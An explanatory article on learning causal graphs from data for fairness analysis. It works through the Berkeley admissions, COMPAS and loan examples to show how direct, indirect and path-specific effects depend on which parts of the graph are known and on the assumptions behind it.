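# Learning causal graphs from data for fairness analysis, and where local discovery falls short

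## Causal graphs and what data can say about them

Causal fairness analysis is a branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how a protected attribute, such as race or sex, becomes associated with a decision, such as a loan, a risk score or a university place. Its main tool is the causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another stands for a direct cause. Throughout, X is the protected attribute and Y is the decision. Many methods assume that a detailed graph is already available, which *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) calls a demanding assumption in practice. An analyst without a graph has to draw one from expert knowledge, learn one from records, or combine the two approaches.

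### One gap, several explanations

The standard example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) reports that the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. But each department chose its own students, and within departments there was no general bias against women. Department A admitted 62% of its 825 male applicants and 82% of its 108 female applicants, while Department F admitted 6% of the men and 7% of the women. Men had applied in large numbers to departments that admitted most applicants, and women to departments that rejected most. When Freedman and colleagues weighted the six largest departments the same way for both sexes, the overall admission rates were 39% for men and 43% for women.

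In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) use a small model of the case with two kinds of department, arts and sciences. The gap in admission rates equals α + λβ, where α is the extra chance of admission that a man gets directly, λ is how much more likely men are than women to apply to the sciences, and β is how much easier the sciences are to enter. The gap in their data is 14 percentage points. This fits α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, with no direct preference for men, but it fits α = 0.14, λ = 0 and β = 0.7 equally well, with direct preference accounting for the whole gap.

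| | Gap runs through department | Gap is direct |
|---|---|---|
| Men applying to sciences | 70% | 50% |
| Women applying to sciences | 50% | 50% |
| Men's admission rate, sciences / arts | 80% / 10% | 94% / 24% |
| Women's admission rate, sciences / arts | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% |
| Men's admission rate overall | 59% | 59% |
| Women's admission rate overall | 45% | 45% |

An auditor who has only the last two rows cannot tell these universities apart.

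Confounding can also create a gap when X has no effect on Y. Suppose X is religion. Place of birth influences both the religion people grow up with and the bank branch they later use. If some branches are stricter than others, loan rates will differ by religion even though religion has no effect on them. The COMPAS risk score, which courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending, may combine all of these mechanisms. Non-white defendants were 9 percentage points more likely to get a high-risk label. Plečko and Bareinboim note that part of this gap may come directly from race and part through juvenile and prior offence counts. Another part may arise because race is correlated with age and gender in that population, and these also affect the prediction.

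More detailed tables help in the Berkeley model, but not in general. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) gives two sets of equations, with different arrows, that produce the same joint distribution of attribute, features, true outcome and prediction. In one set, the attribute affects the prediction only through a feature that the analyst accepts as legitimate, while in the other it bypasses that feature. No criterion based on the distribution alone can therefore distinguish the two cases, however many columns it uses.

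### Arrows, paths and interventions

An arrow from M to Y means that changing M can change Y while every other variable in the graph stays fixed. M is then a parent of Y, and Y is a child of M. The descendants of a variable are all the variables that can be reached by following arrows forwards from it. In the graphs used here, following arrows forwards never leads back to the starting variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. For example, sex may be a direct cause of admission in a graph with only those two variables, but no longer be one when department is added. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one.

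A path through three variables can take three forms. In the chain X → M → Y, M is a mediator because it lies on a directed path from X to Y. In the fork X ← C → Y, C is a common cause of X and Y, so it confounds the relation between them. In X → S ← Y, S is a collider on the path because both arrows point into it.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the rest of the system alone. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into the variable. The distribution of Y after such an intervention is usually written P(Y | do(X = x)), while P(Y | X = x) is its distribution among cases where X happened to equal x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where the two differ widely. A woman has a potassium deficiency one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with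 probability 0.9; on other days each has probability 0.1. The chance of a migraine is about 65% on days with a banana and 12% on days without. But bananas don't affect her migraines, so she would have them on 26% of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) whether somebody made her eat a banana every day or forbade them.

Intervening on race or sex is an awkward idea, since no experimenter can assign either at random. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore separate the attribute from its proxies, such as a person's name, because it is easier to imagine intervening on a proxy.

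### Reading independences off a graph

A causal graph also implies that certain variables will be unrelated in the data, and d-separation is the rule for finding them. Under this rule, association passes along a path, whichever way the arrows point, unless something blocks it. Chains and forks are open until the analyst holds the middle variable fixed. In the left-hand column of the table, for instance, sex and admission are associated overall but not among applicants to the sciences. A collider blocks its path unless the analyst holds fixed the collider or any of its descendants. A set of variables d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them, and X and Y are then independent given that set in any distribution compatible with the graph.

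Conditioning on a collider can create an association between two unrelated variables. Judea Pearl's chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* gives the example of a graduate school that admits people with either high grades or musical talent. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 500 with high grades and 500 with low, and 100 in each half are musical, so grades and musical talent are unrelated among applicants. The school admits all 500 people with high grades and the 100 musical people with low grades. Among its students, 20% of those with high grades are musical, compared with 100% of those with low grades. The two traits are associated here only because the analysis leaves out the applicants who were rejected.

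Fairness data often have this form. For example, a lender has repayment records only for the people it lent to. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) uses causal graphs to represent such selection bias and other measurement problems, such as proxy labels, and to calculate how far each could move a fairness metric.

### Different graphs, same data

Suppose an analyst has three columns, X, M and Y, and finds that X and Y are associated overall but independent once M is fixed. Both the chain X → M → Y and the fork X ← M → Y fit this pattern. The chain generates records with probability P(x)·P(m | x)·P(y | m) and the fork with probability P(m)·P(x | m)·P(y | m). Since P(x)·P(m | x) and P(m)·P(x | m) both equal P(x, m), any table that could come from the chain could equally come from the fork. The same is true of the reversed chain X ← M ← Y. The collider X → M ← Y differs from these three because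 it makes X and Y independent overall and dependent once M is fixed. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) begins with these four graphs, three of which are equivalent.

Chain and fork fit the data equally well, but the difference matters a great deal for a discrimination claim, because the whole gap is an effect of X through M in the chain, while X has no effect on Y in the fork. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) works through the case where X also has a direct arrow into Y. If M is a mediator, the total effect of X is the plain difference in rates. If the arrow between X and M is reversed, M becomes a confounder, and the total effect is the average of the differences within each level of M. With the left-hand figures in the table, the total effect is 14 points if M is a mediator and zero if it is a confounder. An arrow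 from department to sex is implausible, but an arrow between disability and occupation could plausibly point either way.

Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs imply the same independences if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders. Two graphs have the same skeleton if they join the same pairs of variables, regardless of the arrows' direction. An unshielded collider is a collider whose two parents have no arrow between them. Graphs that match in both respects form an equivalence class, and conditional independence tests cannot distinguish among them.

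A CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph) represents a whole Markov equivalence class in one graph. It has the skeleton that all members share, with an arrow on each edge that points the same way in every member and a plain line on the rest. Some arrows belong to unshielded colliders, and others are included because the opposite direction would create a new unshielded collider or a cycle.

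For example, suppose a dataset records race (X), age (A), prior offences (M) and a risk score (Y). Tests find that race and age are independent, and that each is independent of the score once prior offences are fixed. The only edges are then those joining M to each of the other three variables. Since race and age are independent without fixing M, M must be a collider between them: X → M ← A. The remaining edge must run M → Y, because an arrow from Y into M would create another unshielded collider, X → M ← Y, which the tests rule out. Every edge now has a direction. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) uses a graph of this shape to illustrate unique recovery. Without the age column, the same records give only X – M – Y, with neither edge directed. The direction of the edge between M and Y therefore depended on age, even though age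 is not a neighbour of X or Y.

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applied three discovery algorithms to the Adult Census data, a common benchmark for predicting who has a high income. The algorithms often returned a CPDAG with undirected edges instead of a single graph. Larger samples do not solve this problem. Binkytė and colleagues generated 100,000 records from a known graph with seven edges, and three algorithms that search for an equivalence class left three of the edges undirected, as they would at any sample size. Knowing that one particular variable came before another would have directed at least two of them.

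The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. Once the blanket is fixed, no other variable in the graph adds information about that variable. In the example above, the blanket of X contains M and A. Race and age are unrelated, but A is included because fixing M opens the path between them. The blanket of Y is M alone. When the decision comes last in time, it has no children among the measured variables, so its Markov blanket is just its parents.

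### Three assumptions, and how fairness data break them

The causal Markov assumption is that every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Analysts need it to infer independences from a graph. Coarse recording alone can violate it. Suppose income affects both where people live and whether they repay a loan, but the bank records income only as high or low. People in the "low" group still differ in income, so neighbourhood and repayment remain associated after the analyst conditions on the recorded value. A learning method may then add an edge between them even though neither causes the other.

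Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the population follows from the graph. It fails when the effects along two paths cancel exactly. In linear models, the parameter values that produce such a cancellation have measure zero, and the online notes *Graphical Causal Models* compare it to an "elaborate conspiracy" among the distributions. Exact cancellation is therefore unlikely in nature, but adjusting a decision rule for fairness can produce it. Kilbertus and colleagues show how to build such a rule in a linear example. A proxy P, such as a name, affects a feature F with strength β. The designer sets the score to a multiple of F − βP, so that P's influence through F and its direct influence sum to zero. P and the score are then independent once X is fixed. A method that assumes faithfulness would delete the arrow from P to the score, even though the formula contains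 P.

The remaining assumption, called causal sufficiency, is that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. It is probably the least plausible of the three for social data. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) lists prior discrimination, institutional exclusion and unequal access to resources as processes that can affect several recorded variables without being recorded themselves. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) also treats unmeasured confounding as a common way for a causal model to be wrong.

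Comparing Berkeley's admission rates for men and women within departments depends on this assumption. Suppose that mathematical preparation, which the admissions table omits, affects both which department applicants choose and their chance of admission. Department is then a collider between sex and preparation, and comparing men with women within one department opens the path sex → department ← preparation → admission. If women applied to the sciences only when they were unusually well prepared, equal admission rates there could hide a stricter standard for women.

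Hidden causes also weaken the evidence about direction. If X and Y are each associated with M, independent of each other overall, and dependent given M, the only graph without hidden causes that fits is X → M ← Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, if hidden causes are allowed, the same pattern also fits a graph with no arrows among the three variables, in which one unmeasured cause affects both X and M and another affects both M and Y.

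## Choosing the fairness measure and the part of the graph it needs

Every learned arrow rests on assumptions like these, so it is best to rely on as few as possible. The number needed depends on the question. To decide whether a lender used race itself, a court needs to know what went directly into the decision. To work out how much of a racial gap in lending comes from the use of postal codes, a regulator also needs to know how race, postal code and income affect one another.

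### A loan example with a known graph

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) uses a loan application to separate these questions. In the example, race affects the decision directly and also through postal code and income. The paper treats income as a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, but postal code as a redlining variable, meaning a mediator that the lender cannot justify using in the decision.

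Suppose that postal code (Z) also affects income (I), perhaps because some neighbourhoods are closer to well-paid work. The arrows are then X → Z, X → I, X → Y, Z → I, Z → Y and I → Y. Let x₁ stand for white applicants and x₀ for Black applicants, and let Z = 1 be a postal code the lender favours, I = 1 a high income and Y = 1 an approved loan. The term [x₁] equals 1 for white applicants and 0 for Black applicants. The probabilities are:

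- P(Z = 1) = 0.8 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₀
- P(I = 1) = 0.2 + 0.1[x₁] + 0.4Z
- P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.1[x₁] + 0.2Z + 0.4I

| Postal code | Income | Share of Black applicants | Share of white applicants | Loan rate, Black | Loan rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not favoured | Low | 56% | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Not favoured | High | 14% | 6% | 50% | 60% |
| Favoured | Low | 12% | 24% | 30% | 40% |
| Favoured | High | 18% | 56% | 70% | 80% |
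| All | All | 100% | 100% | 28.8% | 60.8% |

The overall gap is 0.32, but within each combination of postal code and income it is only 0.10.

### Whether race is a parent of the decision

The least demanding measure concerns a single arrow. Plečko and Bareinboim define the structural direct criterion as

SDC = 1 if X is a parent of Y, and 0 if it is not.

An analyst can check this criterion from records by holding the other parents of Y fixed and testing whether X and Y are still associated. In the loan table they are, because white applicants do better in every row. The criterion doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a lender that added 0.001 to white applicants' chances would get the same result as one that added 0.5.

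The controlled direct effect does give a size. It compares two interventions that set X differently but set the mediators M to the same values m:

CDE(m) = E[Y | do(x₁, m)] − E[Y | do(x₀, m)].

If measured variables C account for all the confounding of Y with X and with the mediators, the effect is the average of E[Y | x₁, c, m] − E[Y | x₀, c, m] over the values of C. The analyst needs to hold fixed only the mediators that are parents of Y, since the others affect Y only through them. In the loan example, the effect is 0.10 whichever postal code and income the analyst chooses.

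In other cases the answer varies with m. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, therefore average it over the mediator values in the population, which gives the weighted controlled direct effect:

WCDE = Σ (E[Y | x₁, c, m] − E[Y | x₀, c, m]) P(c) P(m), summed over c and m.

The parents of Y other than X are provably a valid adjustment set for this measure, but the weights still depend on which of those parents are mediators.

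An average can hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that favours young men over young women by 20 percentage points and older women over older men by the same amount. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero, although the company uses gender in every decision. Maasch and colleagues warn that a weighted effect of zero does not rule out direct discrimination. They also write that the controlled direct effect is non-zero if and only if X points directly at Y, but the hiring example contradicts the "if" part. Gender directly affects the decision there, yet the controlled effect is zero at every level of education because the formula averages over age, a confounder.

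Testing the structural criterion avoids this problem, because X and Y remain associated within each age group. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes another solution, in which an auditor compares P(y | x₁, q) with P(y | x₀, q) for every combination q of the other parents' values and clears the decision only if every gap is below a threshold. With many parents, though, some combinations will have few records or none.

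### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect covers every directed path from X to Y:

TE = P(y | do(x₁)) − P(y | do(x₀)).

If X has no parents and no hidden cause in common with Y, this is the difference P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀), which is 0.32 for the loans. Zhang and colleagues assume that X has no parents because they regard a protected attribute as inherent in a person. That is reasonable for sex at birth, but less so for religion, which depends on where a person grows up, or for any attribute in a dataset affected by selection.

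When there are confounders, the total effect is the average over their values c:

TE = Σ [P(y | x₁, c) − P(y | x₀, c)] P(c).

Makhlouf and colleagues show how far the causal effect can be from the plain gap. In their invented example, a school system decides which teachers to fire, and X is whether a teacher's class started the year with low scores. The system fires 5.8% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 5.8% of the rest, so it looks even-handed. But school location affects both the classes' starting scores and the firing decisions. After averaging over location, teachers with low-scoring classes have a 13% chance of being fired, compared with 4.4% for other teachers. In rich areas, 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes are fired, but their low rate in poor areas brings the overall figure down to 5.8%.

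To split the total effect, write M(x₀) for the values an applicant's mediators would take if X were x₀. The natural direct effect changes X for the decision but leaves the mediators as they would have been:

NDE = P(Y(x₁, M(x₀)) = 1) − P(Y(x₀) = 1).

For the loans, this means giving Black applicants' postal codes and incomes to a lender that treats the applicants as white. The approval rate rises from 28.8% to 38.8%, so the effect is 0.10. The natural indirect effect does the opposite, changing the mediators while the lender still treats the applicants as Black:

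NIE = P(Y(x₀, M(x₁)) = 1) − P(Y(x₀) = 1).

This effect is 0.22. Sign conventions vary between papers. Plečko and Bareinboim measure the indirect effect in the opposite direction, from x₁ to x₀, so they subtract it from the direct effect to get the total.

No experiment could produce Y(x₁, M(x₀)), because it combines an applicant's decision under one race with the same applicant's mediators under the other. Computing it from data requires assuming that variables in different hypothetical worlds are independent, which nobody can test directly. Maasch and colleagues prefer controlled effects partly for this reason. Controlled effects also allow confounders of M and Y that are descendants of X, which natural effects do not.

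These direct effects can also differ in size. Suppose the lender favours white applicants only in favoured postal codes, so 0.1[x₁] in the formula for Y becomes 0.1[x₁]Z. The natural direct effect falls to 0.03, since only 30% of Black applicants live there. If the comparison starts from white applicants, treating them as Black lowers Y by 0.08 on average. The weighted controlled effect is 0.055 if the two groups are equally large. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05, taken from Britain's 1975 law on sex discrimination. This lender would be below that threshold on one measure and above it on another, so an auditor should choose the reference group before looking at the results.

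### Effects along chosen paths

The indirect effect of 0.22 combines the postal code, which the lender may not use, with income, which it may. A path-specific effect separates them. For a set of paths π, let do(x₁|π) mean that the change from x₀ to x₁ travels along the paths in π while every other path still carries x₀. Then

SE(π) = P(y | do(x₁|π)) − P(y | do(x₀)).

For direct discrimination, π contains only the arrow X → Y. Zhang and colleagues compute this effect from the whole network:

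SE(direct) = Σ P(y | x₁, q) Π P(v | pa(v)) − P(y | x₀).

Here q stands for the values of Y's other parents and pa(v) for the values of V's parents. The product runs over every variable V except X and Y, with X set to x₀ wherever it appears, and the sum runs over all values of those variables.

Most of this expression disappears. Any descendants of Y sum to one and drop out. The rest of the product is the distribution of the remaining variables after setting X to x₀. The joint distribution contains the same factors multiplied by P(x₀), because X has no parents. Dividing by P(x₀) shows that the product equals the ordinary conditional distribution given x₀. The first factor depends only on q, so the sum over everything else leaves P(q | x₀):

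SE(direct) = Σ P(y | x₁, q) P(q | x₀) − P(y | x₀), summed over q.

This formula does not include arrows between mediators or variables that are not parents of Y. In the loan table, it applies white applicants' approval rates to Black applicants' shares: 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.388. Subtracting 0.288 gives 0.10. The same reasoning gives the whole indirect effect as Σ P(y | x₀, q) P(q | x₁) − P(y | x₀), which is 0.22. Both calculations need applicants from a group at every combination of values where they apply that group's approval rates.

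The redlining effect does not simplify in this way. In this case π contains every directed path from X to Y that passes through a redlining variable. The analyst first sorts the children of X into two groups. One group, S, contains each child that is a redlining variable with a path to Y, or that has a path to Y through one. The other group contains the remaining children. In the formula, children in S respond to x₁ and the other children respond to x₀:

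SE(redlining) = Σ Π P(s | x₁, other parents of S) · Π P(h | x₀, other parents of H) · Π P(o | pa(o)) − P(y | x₀).

The three products run over the children in S, the children H outside it, and the variables O that are not children of X. In the loan example Z is in S, while I and Y are not, because no path from income to the loan goes through postal code. The formula becomes

Σ P(z | x₁) P(i | x₀, z) P(y | x₀, z, i) − P(y | x₀) = 0.468 − 0.288 = 0.18.

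This 0.18 has two parts. A favoured postal code improves the chance of a loan directly, and it also raises income, which improves the chance again. Letting only income respond to x₁ gives the remaining route, X → I → Y:

Σ P(z | x₀) P(i | x₁, z) P(y | x₀, z, i) − P(y | x₀) = 0.328 − 0.288 = 0.04.

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) defines the effect through a second mediator alone in the same way, with the first mediator held at the value it would take under x₀. The loan results are:

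| Route | Effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 |
| Through postal code | 0.18 |
| Through income alone | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.32 |

The effects along the different routes add up here because each influence on the loan is a separate term. Zhang and colleagues note that this isn't always the case. If the lender again favours white applicants only in favoured postal codes, the direct effect is 0.03 and the redlining effect is 0.18, but the combined effect through both sets of paths is 0.26. The additional 0.05 comes from changing race and postal code at once.

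Sorting the children of X requires knowing more of the graph than finding the parents of Y does. The analyst has to know which variables are children of X, which variables descend from each child, and which way the arrows between mediators point. If income affected postal code, rather than postal code affecting income, the direct effect would stay the same, but the analyst could no longer compute the redlining effect from the records.

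### When the data cannot separate two paths

Suppose the regulator wants only the effect along X → Z → Y, and not the effect that postal code has through income. Postal code would then have to take its value under x₁ when the lender looks at it and its value under x₀ when it influences income. Such a variable is called a recanting witness, after a witness in court who changes testimony. For a path set π, a recanting witness is a child W of X such that, among the paths to Y that begin with X → W, at least one is in π and at least one is not.

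Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, derived graphical conditions for computing such effects. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the result for graphs without hidden variables. The effect along π is computable if and only if π has no recanting witness, which means that each arrow out of X must carry a single value. The loan graph has four directed paths from X to Y and so sixteen possible sets of paths, but only eight of these sets give each of the three arrows out of X a single value. For a graph of the same shape, *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) finds that the direct effect and the effect through the second mediator alone are computable, while the effects along the two paths through the first mediator generally can't be separated without stronger assumptions.

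To see why, suppose the lender changes the loan rule to add 0.2 to the approval probability for applicants who have both a favoured postal code and a high income. The effect along X → Z → Y now depends on the share of applicants who would live in a favoured postal code both if they were white and if they were Black. The records show that 80% would if white and 30% would if Black, but nobody observes the same person as both. The share who would in both cases could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, which puts the effect between 0.104 and 0.120. Under the original rule, the effect is 0.10 whatever this share is, but only because that rule has no interaction between postal code and income. An analyst who relies on this is making an assumption about the form of the approval equation that is not in the graph.

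The range is narrow in this example, and an auditor might well accept it. Zhang and colleagues instead propose a repair that does not need the exact value. For each recanting witness, they remove the arrow into Y from any parent that the witness reaches through a redlining variable. This closes the forbidden paths, however small their effect, but it also removes any legitimate information those parents contributed to the decision.

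The criterion also assumes that the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) looked at two published path-specific analyses of the Adult census data, one by Chiappa and one by Nabi and Shpitser. Neither analysis met the conditions that guarantee the effects can be computed.

### Fairness for each person and under every intervention

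Counterfactual fairness asks whether a particular person would have received the same decision with a different protected attribute. Write u for everything unmeasured that distinguishes one person from another. The strict version requires

Y(x₁, u) = Y(x₀, u) for every u.

Plečko and Bareinboim find the original definition ambiguous. It puts probabilities on the decision for a given person, but once u is fixed no randomness remains. A weaker reading compares averages among people with the same recorded attribute and the same other characteristics:

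P(Y(x₁) = 1 | x, v) = P(Y(x₀) = 1 | x, v) for all x and v,

where v covers the recorded variables other than X and Y. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) connects counterfactual fairness to path-specific fairness, which requires that changing the attribute along chosen paths leave the decision unchanged. The two coincide when the chosen set contains every path from X to Y.

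A complete graph is usually not enough to check either version. Given the figures above, anywhere from 71% to 100% of the Black applicants in postal codes the lender does not favour would have lived in a favoured one had they been white. The graph and the records fit every value in that range. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that measures that condition on a mediator or on the decision have this problem even when the analyst knows the full graph, except in degenerate cases such as a missing path.

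Kusner and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual fairness, got round this by assuming the full set of equations, including the unmeasured variables. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a three-step calculation in which the analyst estimates a person's unmeasured characteristics from their record, changes X, and recomputes every variable downstream of X. The result therefore depends on the assumed equations as well as the arrows in the graph.

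Two tasks are easier. A non-zero total effect is enough to show that a decision is not counterfactually fair, because some individual decisions must change when X does. The loan rule has a non-zero total effect, so it is not counterfactually fair. A designer can also guarantee counterfactual fairness by using only variables that do not descend from X, which requires only a list of X's descendants. In the loan example, this leaves no inputs, because race affects both postal code and income.

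Interventional fairness stays with averages but asks for equality under many interventions. For a set K of variables other than X and Y, a decision is K-fair if

P(y | do(x₁, k)) = P(y | do(x₀, k)) for every value k.

It is interventionally fair if this holds for every K. An empty K gives the total effect, and a K that contains all the other variables gives a controlled direct effect. For the loans, the gap is 0.32 with nothing fixed, 0.14 with postal code fixed, 0.20 with income fixed and 0.10 with both fixed. Justifiable fairness is looser because it only considers sets that contain every admissible variable. If income is admissible, the relevant gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so the loan rule fails it too.

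An auditor who has only records needs the graph to compute these two notions. Makhlouf and colleagues write that the notions need no causal model, only a division of the variables into admissible and inadmissible ones, but that would be true if someone could carry out the interventions. Setting everyone's income to high gives a gap of 0.20, while comparing white and Black applicants who already have high incomes gives about 0.17. The results differ because high earners are more likely to live in favoured postal codes, so looking only at high earners raises the share living there, and raises it more among Black applicants than among white ones. The correct calculation averages over postal code given race alone, and the analyst must know that postal code affects income to choose it.

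### Sorting variables into confounders and mediators

Many audits measure only how much of a gap is direct, indirect or due to confounding. For these, Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model replaces the detailed graph with four groups: X, Y, the confounders C, which X does not affect, and the mediators M. X and C can each affect M and Y, and M can affect Y. X and C may be associated through unmeasured causes, but the model allows no other hidden confounding between the groups. For the COMPAS risk score, an analyst puts age and gender in C, and the offence counts and the degree of the charge in M. The analyst does not need to decide whether juvenile offences affect prior ones.

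The total effect has the same formula as before, and the other two are

NDE = Σ [P(y | x₁, c, m) − P(y | x₀, c, m)] P(m | x₀, c) P(c)

NIE = Σ P(y | x₀, c, m) [P(m | x₁, c) − P(m | x₀, c)] P(c),

with both sums over c and m. The mediators appear only as a block, in P(m | x, c), so the arrows inside the block cannot change the result. Plečko and Bareinboim prove the same for the arrows inside C, and for versions of these effects within one protected group or one level of the confounders. In the loan example, an analyst who knows only that postal code and income are mediators still gets 0.10 for the direct effect and 0.22 for the indirect one.

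Putting a variable in the wrong group does more damage. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as a mediator. If the loan analyst treats it as a confounder, the direct effect is still 0.10, but the total effect drops from 0.32 to 0.14. The other 0.18, which is the redlining effect, is then counted as a spurious association that race did not cause. Either choice might be right for a given population, depending on whether race influenced where people live or the two only share historical causes.

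The groups are also too coarse for some legal questions. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reads the US doctrine of disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects. For other routes it uses business necessity, the legal idea that a decision-maker may use a variable correlated with the protected attribute if it is relevant to the business. Its definition judges the direct, indirect and spurious routes each as a whole. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) acknowledges that the standard model can distinguish only these three, while a detailed graph allows other sets of paths. The three groups cannot handle a lender that may use income but not postal code, because only part of its indirect effect of 0.22 is permitted. Plečko and Bareinboim later extended their framework to split the groups when some of the variables are a business necessity, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes.

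Hidden confounding can also require an analyst to examine the individual variables in a group. If a hidden cause affects both the mediators and the decision, the total effect is still computable, but the direct and indirect effects are computable only if the arrows among the mediators provide another way to calculate them. If a hidden cause affects both the confounders and the decision, none of these measures is computable unless the analyst models the confounders separately, and even that may not help. Plečko and Bareinboim find that if a hidden cause affects both X and Y, none of the measures is computable from the records, however much detail the analyst adds about the other variables.

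Without hidden confounding, and with a decision that comes last in time, the measures need the following parts of the graph:

| Measure | Loan example | Graph knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Structural direct criterion | 1 | Parents of Y |
| Controlled direct effect, all other parents fixed | 0.10 | Parents of Y |
| Weighted controlled direct effect | 0.10 | Parents of Y, and which of them are mediators |
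| Total effect | 0.32 | Confounders of X and Y; nothing more if X has no parents |
| Natural direct effect | 0.10 | Parents of Y if X has no parents; otherwise the confounders and mediators as groups |
| Natural indirect effect | 0.22 | Same as for the natural direct effect |
| Path-specific effect through postal code | 0.18 | Children of X, the paths each one starts, and the parents of the variables on those paths; no recanting witness |
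| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | To confirm it for a given rule, usually the full equations; to design a fair rule, a list of X's descendants |
| Interventional fairness | Fails | A valid adjustment set for every choice of K, which usually means the whole graph |

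## Fixing the variables, the time order and prior knowledge

Most of these measures depend on the parents of Y, which in turn depend on choices the analyst makes before running any algorithm. The analyst must decide what Y is, which other variables to include, and what to assume about their time order.

### Choosing the outcome

In the COMPAS records, Y could be either the risk score or whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Plečko and Bareinboim study the score, while Binkytė and colleagues study violent reoffending. An arrow from race to the score would be evidence about the people who built or used it, while an arrow to reoffending would be evidence about defendants' lives, and perhaps about the police, since such records usually capture rearrests and not the offences themselves.

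An analyst who studies the score should also exclude reoffending from the other variables. A high score can keep someone in jail, which affects whether that person reoffends, so controlling for reoffending would mean controlling for an effect of the score, Y. In the Adult census data, income results from the choices of many employers and of the workers themselves, so an arrow from sex to income cannot show who discriminated.

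### Choosing and coding the columns

Binkytė and colleagues use five columns from the COMPAS dataset: race, sex, age, prior offences and reoffending. Leaving out a parent of the decision, such as the charge degree, can make an indirect effect look direct.

The way a variable is coded can hide an effect or remove an arrow from the graph. If a lender favours one minority and disfavours another, a column that records only "white" or "non-white" may show no gap because the two effects cancel, as in the earlier hiring example. The Adult data record education twice, as a category and as a number. Once one column is fixed, the other cannot vary, so each will test as unrelated to income given the other. An algorithm that relies on such tests may then delete both arrows into income. Dropping one of the columns solves this.

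### Who is missing from the records

Court records contain only people whom the police arrested. Suppose that race and age are unrelated in a city, and that half of each racial group is young. The police arrest 20% of young Black residents and 5% of older ones, compared with 8% of young white residents and 4% of older ones. Then 80% of Black defendants are young, compared with 67% of white defendants. Race and age are associated among defendants because arrest is a collider between them and is held fixed in the records. The association would disappear only if race multiplied the arrest rate by the same factor at every age.

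An algorithm that assumes no selection will join race and age with an edge, although neither causes the other. In the Adult data, one algorithm that Binkytė and colleagues used left an undirected edge between sex and age. Selection could have produced that edge if the sample covers mainly people in work and women leave work at different ages from men. The total effect of sex on income is 0.196 if the edge points from sex to age, and 0.157 if it points from age to sex. An undirected edge between race and age also changes the COMPAS results.

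Neither arrow is believable, but if selection explains the edge, the lower figure is better because it holds age fixed, which blocks the path from sex through selection and age to income. Holding age fixed does not account for unrecorded influences on selection. If the police arrest Black residents for less serious conduct, equal risk scores could hide a stricter standard for Black defendants, just as unrecorded mathematical preparation could hide a stricter standard for women at Berkeley.

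### Time tiers

Binkytė and colleagues sort the variables into ordered tiers. A variable may cause others in its own tier or in later tiers, but not in earlier ones.

| Data | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race, sex, age | Prior offences | Reoffending |
| Adult | Sex, age | Education, marital status | Type of employer, hours, income |

Tiers can replace evidence that the data lack. In the earlier example with race, prior offences and a risk score, placing the three variables in separate tiers directs both edges even without the age column. But tiers only rule arrows out. They do not show that an edge exists, and they do not determine direction within a tier, so income could still be a cause of hours in the Adult data.

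The time order is also an assumption about which variables can affect which, even when it looks factual. The Adult data describe each person at one moment, so they don't show whether marital status or income changed first. Putting marital status before income rules out the possibility that earning more makes someone more likely to marry.

### Does X have no causes, and Y no effects?

Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, propose a standard set of three tiers for fairness work, with protected attributes first, Y last and everything else in between. They argue that nothing in the setting can change a protected attribute (a school does not change a pupil's gender, for instance) and that the information behind a decision exists before the decision is made.

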